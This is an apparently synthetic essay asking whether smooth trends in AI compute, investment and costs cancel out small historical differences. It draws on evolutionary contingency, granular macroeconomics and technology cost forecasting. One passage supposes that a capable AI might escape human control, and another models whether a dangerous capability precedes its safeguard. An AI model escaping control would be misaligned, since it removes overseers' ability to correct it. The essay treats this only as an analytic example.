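# Do Large-Scale Trends in Compute, Investment and Algorithms Cancel Out Small Differences in the Path of AI?

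## What would it mean for a trend to cancel out small differences?

The history of artificial intelligence contains many accidents and some very regular trends. Computing power gets cheaper, companies buy more of it, and researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation. These trends have continued for many years while projects failed, firms folded and researchers changed jobs. If history ran again with one detail changed, would AI arrive at about the same time, in about the same form and with about the same effects on people?

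One way to make this question precise is to compare two histories that are identical until a single small event happens differently, and ask how much they differ ten years later.

A real candidate for the event occurred at Google in early 2017, when a small team was building a translation system around self-attention, a method in which a neural network processes each word by drawing on all the other words in the passage at once. The system was about as good as the best existing ones but had stopped improving. Then Noam Shazeer, a veteran Google engineer, overheard the team talking as he walked past a colleague's workspace, liked the idea and joined. He rewrote the code, and the new version soon beat every earlier system. Its design, the transformer, became the basis of ChatGPT and its competitors. Suppose that in the second history Shazeer takes a different route and doesn't overhear the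 team. Does that world have the same chatbots in 2027, the same ones a year late, or something else entirely?

A *small difference* is a change in one event, person or decision between two otherwise identical histories, whatever its physical origin. Shazeer's choice of corridor is an example. An *aggregate trend* is a quantity summed or averaged over many actors and followed over time, such as the total computing power devoted to AI. Shazeer's choice isn't visible on a chart of total computing power, but it may still have affected the trend. Had he chosen differently, the line might have been just as smooth but well below the current one, and we can't observe that other history to compare them.

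### A ball in a bowl and a ball on a ridge

A ball released inside a bowl rolls down, swings back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom. If it is released again from a few centimeters away, it comes to rest in the same place. *Damping* means that the gap a small difference opens between two histories shrinks over time. The bottom of the bowl is an *attractor*, a state or path that a system returns to from many different starting points. John Beatty's 2006 article *Replaying Life's Tape* uses a marble for the same purpose and adds that nothing about the marble at rest shows where it started.

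Damping needs a mechanism. Without friction, the ball in the bowl would swing forever, and the two runs would never converge. Someone who thinks the absence of the transformer would have made no lasting difference must therefore explain what would have acted as friction. Perhaps another laboratory was close to the same idea, or perhaps an older method would have produced similar results with more hardware.

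On a ridge the opposite happens. Two balls that start two millimeters apart, on either side of the crest, roll into different valleys and end up kilometers apart. Which valley a ball ends up in is a matter of *contingency*, meaning that it depends on particular earlier events that could have gone differently.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how lasting the effects of present events could be, compares history to a ball that rolls over uneven ground and finally settles in some valley, or to a roulette ball, which always ends in some slot. Each valley is an attractor, so the fact that a process will settle down is no evidence that it would settle in the same place twice. There is probably no general answer to whether history damps small differences, because a single landscape can have both valleys and ridges. The answer depends on where the ball is when it is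 nudged and how hard the nudge is.

### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have argued for decades about whether evolution would turn out the same way if it were rerun, and their distinctions carry over well to AI. The thought experiment comes from the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* rewinding the history of life to a point in the deep past and letting it run again to see whether the result looked anything like the original.

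Gould's main example was the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils in western Canada from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. It holds many kinds of strange animals, but only a few of the groups left descendants. One survivor was *Pikaia*, a small creature that may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould suspected that survival had depended more on luck than on merit. If evolution were replayed, *Pikaia* might die out, and there would then be no fish, mammals or people. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* reproduces a passage in which Gould called the chance of anything like human intelligence in a replay "vanishingly small".

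According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution* (2019), later researchers moved many of the strangest Burgess animals onto the early branches of groups that still exist, such as the arthropods. It is an open question how much this weakens Gould's argument.

Simon Conway Morris, one of the paleontologists whose work on these fossils Gould had relied on, came to the opposite conclusion. His argument rests on convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, lists many cases. Flight evolved at least twice, and quite possibly four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs that include the ancestors of birds. Some single-celled organisms have evolved a camera-like eye, and another has evolved into something very like a tapeworm. He infers from such cases that evolution has few workable options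 and repeatedly arrives at the same ones, and that something very like a human was inevitable. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* reports an image for this view, in which gravity pulls a drop of water along the easiest path and the drop always reaches the ocean.

One problem with this reply is that convergence depends on how coarsely one describes the outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, agriculture has evolved more than once if the word covers both human farming and what some ants do. With a loose enough description, almost anything converges. Another problem is that the lineages often had a lot in common to begin with. Beatty's article describes the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one island, but every island has a short-legged type that lives on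 twigs, a long-legged type that lives on trunks and on the ground, and two further types for other parts of the tree. The repetition is impressive, but all of these animals started out as *Anolis* lizards. For this sort of reason, Powell and Mariscal (2015) argue in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that only some of the supposed convergences count against Gould.

However, loose description does not explain all of the repetition. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveyed the known gene variants behind visible differences among animals, plants and yeasts, and found that separate groups had often evolved the same trait through independent mutations in the same gene. Individual mutations are unpredictable, but some predictability appears at higher levels and over long periods. People make a similar claim about AI when they point to its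 smooth trends.

Beatty noticed that Gould used "contingency" for two different claims. The first, *unpredictability*, is that exactly the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The second, *causal dependence*, is that the outcome depends on particular earlier events or states, so a different starting point would have led to a different outcome. Whales illustrate causal dependence. Life in water explains why neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remains of a pelvis. Their different ancestry led to different bodies in the same environment.

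Either claim can be true without the other. The result of a well-shaken die is unpredictable, but it doesn't depend on which face was up before the shake. A ball on a ridge may follow strict laws, and so fall the same way every time from the same position, but the valley it ends up in depends entirely on that position. Often both claims are true. The earlier states were then necessary for the outcome but not enough to guarantee it, and Beatty calls such a sequence of events contingent. Anyone who holds that AI would have turned out the same regardless of small differences has to deny both claims.

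The nearest thing to a real replay is an experiment on bacteria by Richard Lenski and colleagues, which Beatty describes in a blog post also titled *Replaying Life's Tape*. Twelve populations of *E. coli* began as identical clones and evolved in identical conditions. Their food included citrate, which this species normally cannot use in such conditions. After 30,000 generations none of the twelve could use it, but by generation 31,500 one could. That population might have had a rare mutation that the others would get sooner or later, or its earlier history might have made it unusually likely to evolve the ability. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so to find out which, they thawed the population's ancestors and ran its evolution again from there. The ability appeared repeatedly. Earlier history had put this population, and apparently no other, within reach of the change.

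Conway Morris accepts the result and calls the contingency genuine but "of only parochial relevance". Most other microorganisms can use citrate, and in the wild *E. coli* can pick up the ability on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange. Both sides seem to be right, because they are answering different questions. Chance determined which of the twelve flasks contained citrate-eating bacteria in a given year, but it had little to do with whether such bacteria exist anywhere.

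### Date, form and consequences

The same thing happens in arguments about AI, so it helps to separate three things that a rerun could change:

- the **date** at which a given capability arrives;
- the **form** it takes, meaning both the technical design of the system and who owns it;
- the **consequences** for people.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy applies Gould's question to technology in general. He asks how much *path dependence* there is, meaning how far early events change which outcome a process reaches in the long run, and finds quite a lot, within limits. Existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, inventors explore these combinations haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to extend it. But only a small part of these combinations may be useful, people can reach the same regularities of nature by many routes, and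 human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Clancy concludes that timing, sequence and details can be influenced a good deal, while the major technologies probably turn up eventually. This is a weaker claim than one about dates, because "eventually" allows for a lot of delay, and it also leaves most of the form of these technologies open.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes further on the date and then stops. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. The same pages leave it entirely open whether humanity survives the result, which Amodei says depends on our character and determination. There is no contradiction in this. (Amodei also runs one of the companies in question,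 and "others would build it anyway" is a convenient thing for such a person to believe. The passage is better as a clear statement of the position than as evidence for it.)

Even if trends fix the date when a capability arrives, they may not fix who develops it or what happens afterwards. The same capability could arrive in the same month whether an American company develops it and sells access or a government develops it and keeps it secret. Even an identical system could have different consequences depending on whether its owner tests it for six months or releases it immediately. Conversely, someone can believe that the consequences are nearly fixed without knowing the date. For example, a person who thinks that any sufficiently capable AI will escape human control may have no idea whether such an AI will arrive in 2028 or 2060.

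Small gaps in one of the three can also become large gaps in another. Even if trends shrink the differences in when a capability arrives, the differences that remain can have large consequences. A delay of eighteen months is hardly visible on a chart that covers forty years, but it might move the arrival of some capability from one presidency to the next, or from before a reliable safety method exists to after.

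We might expect the date to be the steadiest of the three because it depends on many chip buyers, investors and researchers, and differences in their choices tend to average out if they act independently. Ownership depends on a handful of companies and governments, and some of the consequences may depend on a single decision. This expectation is tentative, and it fails if the many buyers, investors and researchers all react to the same few events.

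### Where quantum physics comes in

The story about the two corridors doesn't explain why Shazeer took the other one. If the histories were identical up to that moment and the laws of nature are deterministic, nothing could have made him do so. Beatty makes this complaint about the version of Gould's experiment in which someone alters an early event, since the alteration amounts to a small miracle. Quantum physics removes the need for a miracle because, in the standard account, the exact present state of a system does not fix the result of every microscopic event, such as when an atom decays. Collisions between molecules, and other processes that are sensitive to tiny disturbances, can amplify such events until they change the weather, the timing of a step or which of two people speaks first, so reruns from an identical state would come to differ on their own. On the many-worlds interpretation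 of quantum mechanics, the reruns are more than a thought experiment, because every possible result occurs in its own branch of reality.

This requires distinguishing two kinds of probability. *Quantum chance* is the probability that physics assigns to an outcome given the exact present state. On the many-worlds view, it is the total weight of the branches in which the outcome happens. A radioactive atom has a quantum chance of one half of decaying within its half-life, and knowing more about the atom would not allow a better prediction.

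*Credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, and it reflects ignorance as well as chance. Someone who has never looked up the trillionth decimal digit of pi may reasonably have a credence of one in ten that it is a 7. The quantum chance that it is a 7 is either 0 or 1, because the digit is the same in every branch.

Suppose a person has a credence of 30% that AI will turn out badly. That credence is consistent with AI turning out badly in about 30% of the branches that lead on from today. It is also consistent with nearly all the branches ending the same way, if the person doesn't know which way that is. These two situations are easy to mix up with AI, and people still disagree about which is closer to the truth.

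### The two rival views

According to the damping view, falling hardware costs, potential profits and the order in which discoveries become possible lead nearly every history onto a similar path. If an inventor is missing or a company fails, others soon do the same work. This view is appealing largely because the record looks so regular. In *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Glenn Lockwood quotes Amodei's description of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities behind the volatile news. Lockwood comments that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it, are jagged up close and smooth from a distance.

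On the contingency view, a few inventions, firms and decisions can lead to very different histories, and this may be most true when advanced AI arrives. Forethought lists developments that could plausibly come within present lifetimes, including a global concentration of power and institutions that AI systems enforce indefinitely. Their effects could easily turn out differently, and might last for much of civilization's lifespan. Forethought guesses that about a third of the variance in the long-run future's value will disappear this century.

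A person could accept both views, because the record of regular trends is mostly about dates and capabilities, while Forethought's list is about consequences. The views conflict over what form AI takes, since it is unclear whether a different inventor or owner would have produced much the same system. They also conflict over whether competition would push any owner to use that system in the same way.

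## When do small differences average out, and when do they persist or grow?

The damping view starts from the fact that individual surprises partly offset one another in a large total. A single company may double its orders for AI chips this year or cancel them, but the combined orders of thousands of companies would change much less in percentage terms. The general result is the *law of large numbers*: the average of independent draws from the same distribution approaches the true mean as the number of draws grows.

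The law has conditions, and some of them are doubtful for AI. It also concerns only how large a gap is when it opens, not whether the gap then shrinks, persists or grows. A smooth chart makes it easy to confuse these two questions.

### Many independent actors of the same size

Suppose n organizations spend about the same amount on AI, and across reruns of history each one's spending varies with a standard deviation of σ. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their mean, and its square is the variance. If the variations are independent, the variances add, so the total has a variance of nσ². The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is nσ² divided by n², or σ²/n, and its standard deviation is σ/√n. With 10,000 organizations that each have a standard deviation of 20%, the average has a standard deviation of 20%/100, or 0.2%.

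That figure is for reruns in which everybody's luck changes, and a single small difference has even less effect. If one organization out of 10,000 cuts its spending by 20% and nobody reacts, average spending falls by 0.002%. With only five organizations, the same cut lowers the average by 4%. The assumption that nobody reacts is a strong one, since competitors may copy the cut or buy the chips it frees.

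### Shocks that reach everyone

A rise in interest rates or a ban on chip exports reaches many buyers in the same week. The effects of such a *common shock* don't average out, because everyone moves in the same direction.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two actors, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the total now contains the n separate variances plus n(n−1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair of actors. Dividing by n² gives a variance for the average of

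σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

As n grows, the part with n in it vanishes and ρσ² remains. For actors who each vary by 20%, the standard deviation of the average comes to:

| Number of actors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8.9% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| no limit | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

When two actors' results have a correlation of 0.1, one accounts for only 1% of the variance in the other, so the link is hard to notice in any one pair. But if every pair is correlated this much, the average result across any number of actors varies at least as much as the average across ten independent ones.

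A common shock can separate two possible histories when it depends on something small, such as one official's decision on export rules. Thousands of buyers respond to that same decision, so their responses don't average out and a small difference can change the aggregate trend. If an earthquake happens in both histories, however, it affects both trends in the same way and creates no gap between them. A bumpy trend therefore doesn't prove that small differences changed its path, because the bumps may come from shocks that would have happened in every history.

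### A few large firms

Variations also average out less when some actors are much larger than others. If each actor varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, in percentage terms, the total has a standard deviation of σ√H, where H is the sum of the actors' squared shares, known as the Herfindahl index. Five equal firms each have a share of 0.2, so H is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If σ is 20%, the total has a standard deviation of 8.9%. With shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%, H rises to 0.265 and the standard deviation to 10.3%.

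Adding small firms barely reduces the variation in the total. If five equal firms have 90% of the market and a thousand tiny ones divide the rest, the total still varies by about 8%. The variation depends on the effective number of independent contributors. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) identifies this number as the practical reason why averaging fails when a few top firms dominate. One can estimate it as 1/H, which is 5 for the equal firms and 3.8 for the unequal ones. AI, where a few companies do much of the spending, looks more like these cases than like 10,000 equal actors.

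National economies offer a test, because economists have long disagreed about whether the luck of single firms can affect national output. Robert Lucas argued in 1977 that it averages out. A calculation in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) supports this for firms of equal size: if a million such firms each vary by 12% a year, national output varies by only 0.012%. Actual output varies by about 1%, so on this reasoning the cause must be shocks that hit many firms at once.

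But firms differ greatly in size. The sizes of American firms roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. Gabaix proved that the volatility of output then declines in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms and ln is the natural logarithm, instead of 1/√N. Going from a thousand firms to a million divides 1/√N by about 32 but only halves 1/ln N. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms under Zipf's law, output typically varied by 1.4% a year, more than a hundred times the figure for equal firms.

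To see whether this happens in practice, Gabaix took the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance in each year from 1951 to 2008. For each firm, he calculated the growth of sales per employee, subtracted the group's average growth, and multiplied the result by the firm's sales as a share of GDP. The sum over the 100 firms, which he calls the granular residual, should reflect shocks specific to individual firms rather than common shocks.

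An imaginary economy shows why the subtraction makes sense. One firm makes half of all output, and a million small firms make the rest. In one year GDP grows by 3%, with the large firm growing by 6% and the small ones by about zero on average. A 3% boost to every firm could explain this only if bad luck had also cut the small firms' growth by an average of 3 percentage points. That is almost impossible with a million independent firms, so the growth must have come from the large firm.

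The granular residual of the same year and the two years before it accounted for about 35% of the variation in growth in GDP per person, or 48% when Gabaix subtracted industry averages instead of the group average. He summarizes this as roughly one-third. One of the clearest cases is the ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970. GM's sales were 2.5% of GDP, and its productivity growth was about 20 percentage points below its industry's, which directly lowered GDP by about 0.5%. If effects on the whole economy are three times the direct ones, as Gabaix estimates, the strike explains about half of that year's shortfall in growth.

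How much of this survives scrutiny? Gabaix himself calls the evidence tentative, because a large firm may simply react more strongly than others to a common shock, and the subtraction would then mistake part of the common shock for the firm's own luck. He found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07 between the growth rates of the top 100 firms and concluded that most variation at the level of the firm is its own. That is fair for any single firm. But put a correlation of 0.023 and a volatility of 12% into the formula above, and the average of any number of equal firms still varies by 1.8%, which is about as much as GDP does. Weak correlations between firms are therefore compatible with common shocks being the main cause. (They are also compatible with the reverse, since trade between firms can make their growth rates move together even when every shock starts in a single firm.)

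Another weak point is the assumption that large firms are as volatile as small ones. *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (Yeh, 2021) used confidential census records of all American employers and found that volatility declines steeply with size. With this correction, shocks specific to large firms explain 15% of the fluctuations instead of about 35%. The 2021 paper gives 15% as a maximum, but the published version, *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship* (2025), gives it as a lower bound, so it is probably best to treat it as a rough central figure. The share seems to be larger in France. *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, by Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean, studied all French firms from 1990 to 2007 and found that firm-specific shocks contributed about as much to the volatility of total sales as shocks common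 to a sector or country.

Large firms are steadier than small ones, but not as steady as they would be if their units were independent. If firms consisted of independent units of equal size, a firm 64 times as large as another would be an eighth as volatile. In the data on listed companies that Gabaix cites, it is about half as volatile. He attributes this to new units inheriting the firm's shocks. When Walmart opens more supermarkets, for example, they all depend on the same management. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) rejects the standard models of how firms are made up of smaller units, and reports preliminary evidence that a firm's growth becomes more correlated with the whole economy as the firm gets larger. Similarly, ten thousand researchers who work under one budget and one chief executive can't be counted as ten thousand independent actors.

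The dispute over 15% or 35% also concerns an economy much less concentrated than a market with five firms. Gabaix's measure of concentration, √H, was 5.3% for the United States in 2008, compared with 45% for five equal firms. Such an industry is far too concentrated for averaging alone to plausibly cancel out firm-specific luck.

### Shared suppliers

Firms of similar size can still transmit shocks to one another. In November 2008 Alan Mulally, Ford's chief executive, asked the US Senate to rescue General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's main rivals. He argued that the three companies bought from many of the same suppliers, so the collapse of either rival could disrupt Ford's production within days.

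Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out when such links keep shocks from averaging out. In their model, each industry buys inputs from others, so a productivity shock in one industry passes to its customers, and then to their customers. If a single industry supplies all the rest, a fixed share of its shock reaches total output however many customers it has, so total output never becomes steady. If every industry relies equally on every other, shocks average out at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of industries.

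In this model, long chains don't make total output fragile, even though each industry depends on the one before it. Shocks to individual industries average out just as fast in a ring, where every industry has one supplier and one customer, as in a network where every industry trades with every other, provided that purchased inputs aren't too large a part of production. They average out more slowly when the network is asymmetric, with a few industries supplying very many others.

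The asymmetry can also be further up the supply chain. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two economies in which the main suppliers have exactly the same numbers of customers. Volatility declines as the number of industries grows in one economy, but doesn't decline at all in the other, where the main suppliers share a supplier of their own. For AI, the obvious analogy is several rival developers whose chips come from the same factory.

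Acemoglu and colleagues then looked at American input-output tables from 1972 to 2002, which divide the economy into roughly 400 to 500 industries. A small number of industries, such as wholesale trade and real estate, supplied many others, directly or through a chain. They inferred from this pattern that the volatility of total output falls no faster than 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of industries. With about 2,300 industries that each vary by 5.8%, total output would vary by 0.1% under the 1/√n rule and by 1.8% under the slower rule, which is close to the actual 2%. They call this calculation suggestive because it extends the pattern beyond the level of detail in the data, but a moderate error wouldn't eliminate the large difference between the two estimates.

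A physical example is the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Carvalho argues in *From Micro to Macro via Production Networks* that its economic effects would have stayed largely within the affected areas if it hadn't disrupted supply chains across the country.

### A small gap and a shrinking gap

A shock can open a large gap that later closes. The General Motors strike didn't average out across firms and was large enough to show up in national output, but its effect faded over time. GM's sales fell from 2.5% of GDP in 1969 to 1.8% in 1970 and were back at 2.6% by 1973. A gap can also start out too small to measure and then grow.

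A simple model separates the possibilities. Let x(t) be the percentage by which some quantity lies above or below its trend in year t, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where the noise is that year's new shocks and a is the part of the old deviation that carries over. Take two histories that start 10% apart and then experience identical shocks. Subtract one equation from the other and the noise cancels, so the gap is simply multiplied by a every year.

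| Year | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 10% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 10% | 24.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% | 61.9% |

With a = 0.8, the ball is in a bowl, and the gap halves about every three years. With a = 1.2, it is on a ridge, and the gap grows. With a = 1, it is on a level table, and the gap stays the same. For instance, a laboratory might lose a year's work, then advance at the same speed as before and remain one year behind. A value above 1 requires feedback, such as a lead that brings in revenue to pay for a larger lead, or users who choose whichever design most other people already use.

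In reality, new shocks also differ between histories. If reruns start from the same point and each then gets its own shocks of 2% a year, after ten years they have spread out by 3.3% for a = 0.8, 6.3% for a = 1 and 18.4% for a = 1.2. The spread for a = 0.8 is by then close to its maximum, while the other two keep growing.

When a > 1, averaging delays the point at which a gap becomes large but doesn't prevent it. If gaps grew by 20% a year, the 0.002% gap opened by one organization among 10,000 would take 47 years to reach 10%, while the initial 4% gap among five organizations would take about five. Few processes sustain such feedback for decades. If a gap grows at a = 1.2 for five years while a market is forming and then shrinks at a = 0.8 for another five, it ends up slightly smaller than it started.

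Persistence also complicates the debate about large firms. Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, object that the usual calculations let the economy adjust completely to each shock before the next one arrives. In practice a firm that begins to expand after good news may have to reverse course halfway through. When they weight firms by size, their model reduces to the equation above with a = 0.8, and output growth varies only 15% as much as it would with full adjustment. On this basis they lower the contribution of firm-specific shocks from between a tenth and a third of observed volatility to between about 1.5% and 5%. Their highest estimate, which requires weighting firms in some other way, is about 12%. (These are shares of the standard deviation, so one can't set them directly beside Gabaix's third, which is a share of the variance.)

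Their result is for growth rates, and they note that levels can behave in the opposite way, because slower adjustment makes output change less from one year to the next but spreads its level more widely. The three-case model has the same property. With shocks of 2% a year, the yearly change in x has a standard deviation of 2.1% when a is 0.8 and 2.0% when a is 1. The history that never corrects itself therefore looks slightly smoother from year to year than the one that does.

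### What evidence of damping would look like

Growth can follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart even after a disruption with permanent effects, although such lines are probably the most common argument for the damping view. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year in one history. In another, a crisis stops all growth for one year, after which the doubling resumes. From then on, both histories show smooth exponential growth, but the second always has half as much computing power as the first and remains one year behind.

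So a smooth exponential shows that the growth rate was steady, which is compatible with a = 1. Damping requires growth to be *faster* than the trend after a setback, until the quantity is back on its old path. With a = 0.8, the quantity would grow by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 2 in the year after the crisis and slightly less the next year, and after ten years the delay would be less than six weeks. To test for damping, we can extend the trend in the data from before the shock and check whether the later data return to it. GM's sales pass a rough version of this test. This is unsurprising, because the factories were intact, the workers went back, and customers who couldn't get a car in the autumn of 1970 could presumably buy one later.

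Slow damping is hard to detect. If a is 0.95, a gap of 10% shrinks to about 6% in ten years, but new shocks of 2% a year will have moved the quantity by about 5% over the same period. Ten years of data on a single setback are therefore not enough to tell whether the gap is shrinking slowly or not at all. That would take many shocks or a much longer record.

When growth is fast, even a large and permanent gap between two histories may amount to only a short delay, which supports the damping view. If a quantity doubles every year, a history that is 10% behind the other reaches the same level about eight weeks later, and one that has half as much reaches it a year later. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, having half as much means a delay of 23 years. People who say that AI would have arrived at about the same time anyway may therefore be right even if the gap never closes, as long as a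 delay of a few months doesn't matter.

### When a few months decide the outcome

A few months do matter if the outcome depends on which of two things happens first. Suppose some AI capability is dangerous unless a reliable safeguard already exists, and the safeguard will probably come first. Suppose also that the two dates are independent, and that each follows a bell curve across reruns with a standard deviation of half a year. The variance of the interval between them is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.71 years.

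If the safeguard is due three years before the capability, the gap must shrink by 3/0.71, or 4.2, standard deviations for the capability to come first. That happens in about 1 rerun in 100,000. If the safeguard is due only half a year before, the gap needs to shrink by just 0.71 standard deviations, and the capability comes first in about 24% of the reruns. Each date is as predictable in the second case as in the first. Forecasting a technology to half a year either way would be excellent, but when the two dates are close together, it still leaves their order close to unpredictable.

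A single small difference behaves the same way. A two-month delay to the safeguard, with the capability unaffected, changes which of the two comes first in about 1 history in 50,000 if the expected lead is three years, and in 8% of histories if it is half a year. The delay itself might not show up in any aggregate trend.

Common shocks make averages less steady, but they can make the order of events less likely to change. A financial crisis that delays both the capability and the safeguard by a year leaves their order unchanged. With an expected lead of half a year, a correlation of 0.9 between the two dates reduces the chance of a reversal from 24% to about 1%. A shock that moves the dates in opposite directions, for example by drawing researchers from safety work into product development, makes a reversal more likely. The outcome therefore depends on how much the difference between the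 dates varies, which a chart of total investment or computing power does not show.

The half-year in this example has to be how much each date would vary between reruns of history, which may be much less than a forecaster's uncertainty. Nobody has measured that variation, and the low chance of a reversal with a three-year lead depends heavily on it. If each date varies by a year instead of half a year, that chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 60. With a half-year lead, it rises from 24% to 36%.

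## How steadily have computing power and investment grown?

Computing hardware has one of the longest records of any input to AI, so people who expect small differences to cancel out often begin with it. *Moore's law* started as a prediction by Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. People now also use the name for a steady yearly percentage fall in the cost of any technology. Under *Wright's law*, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If that share is 20% and cumulative output doubles every year, costs fall by 20% a year under both laws.

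If factories stand idle for a year, costs keep falling at the same rate under a strict version of Moore's law, so the lost year makes no difference in the end. Under Wright's law, costs stop falling until production resumes, and they then stay a year behind. Only strict Moore's law therefore has damping built in. The two laws are hard to tell apart because the output of improving technologies has usually grown exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from both laws and found that they nearly always missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

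The boldest claim of steady growth comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted *price-performance*, the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys, from about 1900 onward. It rose smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression, while engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

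That is impressive, but large changes can be hard to see on a chart of this kind. If a logarithmic chart spans fifteen powers of ten, a factor of two takes up 2% of its height, so a depression that permanently halved price-performance would barely show. We also can't observe how computing would have developed without the wars. World War II disrupted civilian industry, but it also led governments to fund some of the first electronic computers. And the rate of growth wasn't constant. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point to long-run studies in which computers improved faster and faster, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less.

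### Do costs return to their old trend?

Farmer and Lafond tested such trends. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and hard disks to polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each past year, they calculated an average rate from the five most recent yearly changes, as a forecaster could have done at the time. They projected that rate up to 20 years ahead and compared the projections with actual costs, which gave them 6,391 forecasts.

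Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is that year's random shock. Each change starts from wherever the cost now stands, and nothing pulls it back to an old trend line. This is the case a = 1 from the previous section, the ball on a level table. The usual alternative draws a fixed line through the data and treats each deviation as a blip that has no effect on the next year.

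The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods, and the errors grew with the horizon as a random walk implies. So the cost of a typical technology does not quickly return to its old path after a shock. A slow return is harder to rule out, because many of the records contain only 15 or 20 yearly figures.

If anything, the shocks tend to continue. A plain random walk predicts squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting 63% of each year's shock repeat in the following year. A cost that comes in 10% above the forecast then ends up about 16% above it and stays there. (Some of this may be an artifact. Many of the figures are averages over a year, and averaging makes successive changes look related.)

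The gaps look less dramatic when we convert them into time. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, with yearly shocks of about 24%. Solar modules improved by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. If the shocks are independent, they add up to the following typical distances from the expected path:

| Years ahead | Transistor cost off by a factor of | Equivalent delay or lead | Solar module cost off by a factor of | Equivalent delay or lead |
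| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 6 months | 1.2 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 years | 1.6 | 4.7 years |
| 40 | 4.6 | 3 years | 2.6 | 9.5 years |

If shocks continued into a second year, the figures given in years for 10 and 40 years ahead would be a little over a third larger. But some of the shocks would have happened in every history, and some are errors in the data, so reruns of history may well differ by less than this. Transistors have larger shocks than solar modules but much smaller delays, because they improve much faster. This supports the view that the *date* of cheap computing doesn't vary much between histories, even though the costs show no sign of damping.

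The errors of forecasters also overstate how much history could have varied. In the random-walk model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate. For a forecast ten years ahead with five years of data, these are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the squared error reflects the forecaster's ignorance of a rate that may be the same in every history.

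These findings may not apply to AI, because Farmer and Lafond looked only at technologies that had improved. They excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost went up.

### Computing power for AI

The record for AI is much shorter. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI (updated November 5, 2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown by 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen by 3.5× a year, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. If spending had stayed flat and other trends had continued, training compute would have grown by only about 1.4× a year (5/3.5).

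The chip supply has grown more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen by 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. At these rates, the share of the supply used by the largest training runs would double every year unless the runs also took longer, and a share can't keep doubling indefinitely.

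How steady the growth looks depends on the starting year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes an earlier Epoch estimate, gives growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. The difference from 2.5× a year is probably due largely to the surge of 2023. Over five years, 2.5× a year amounts to a 98-fold increase and 3.3× a year to a 391-fold one.

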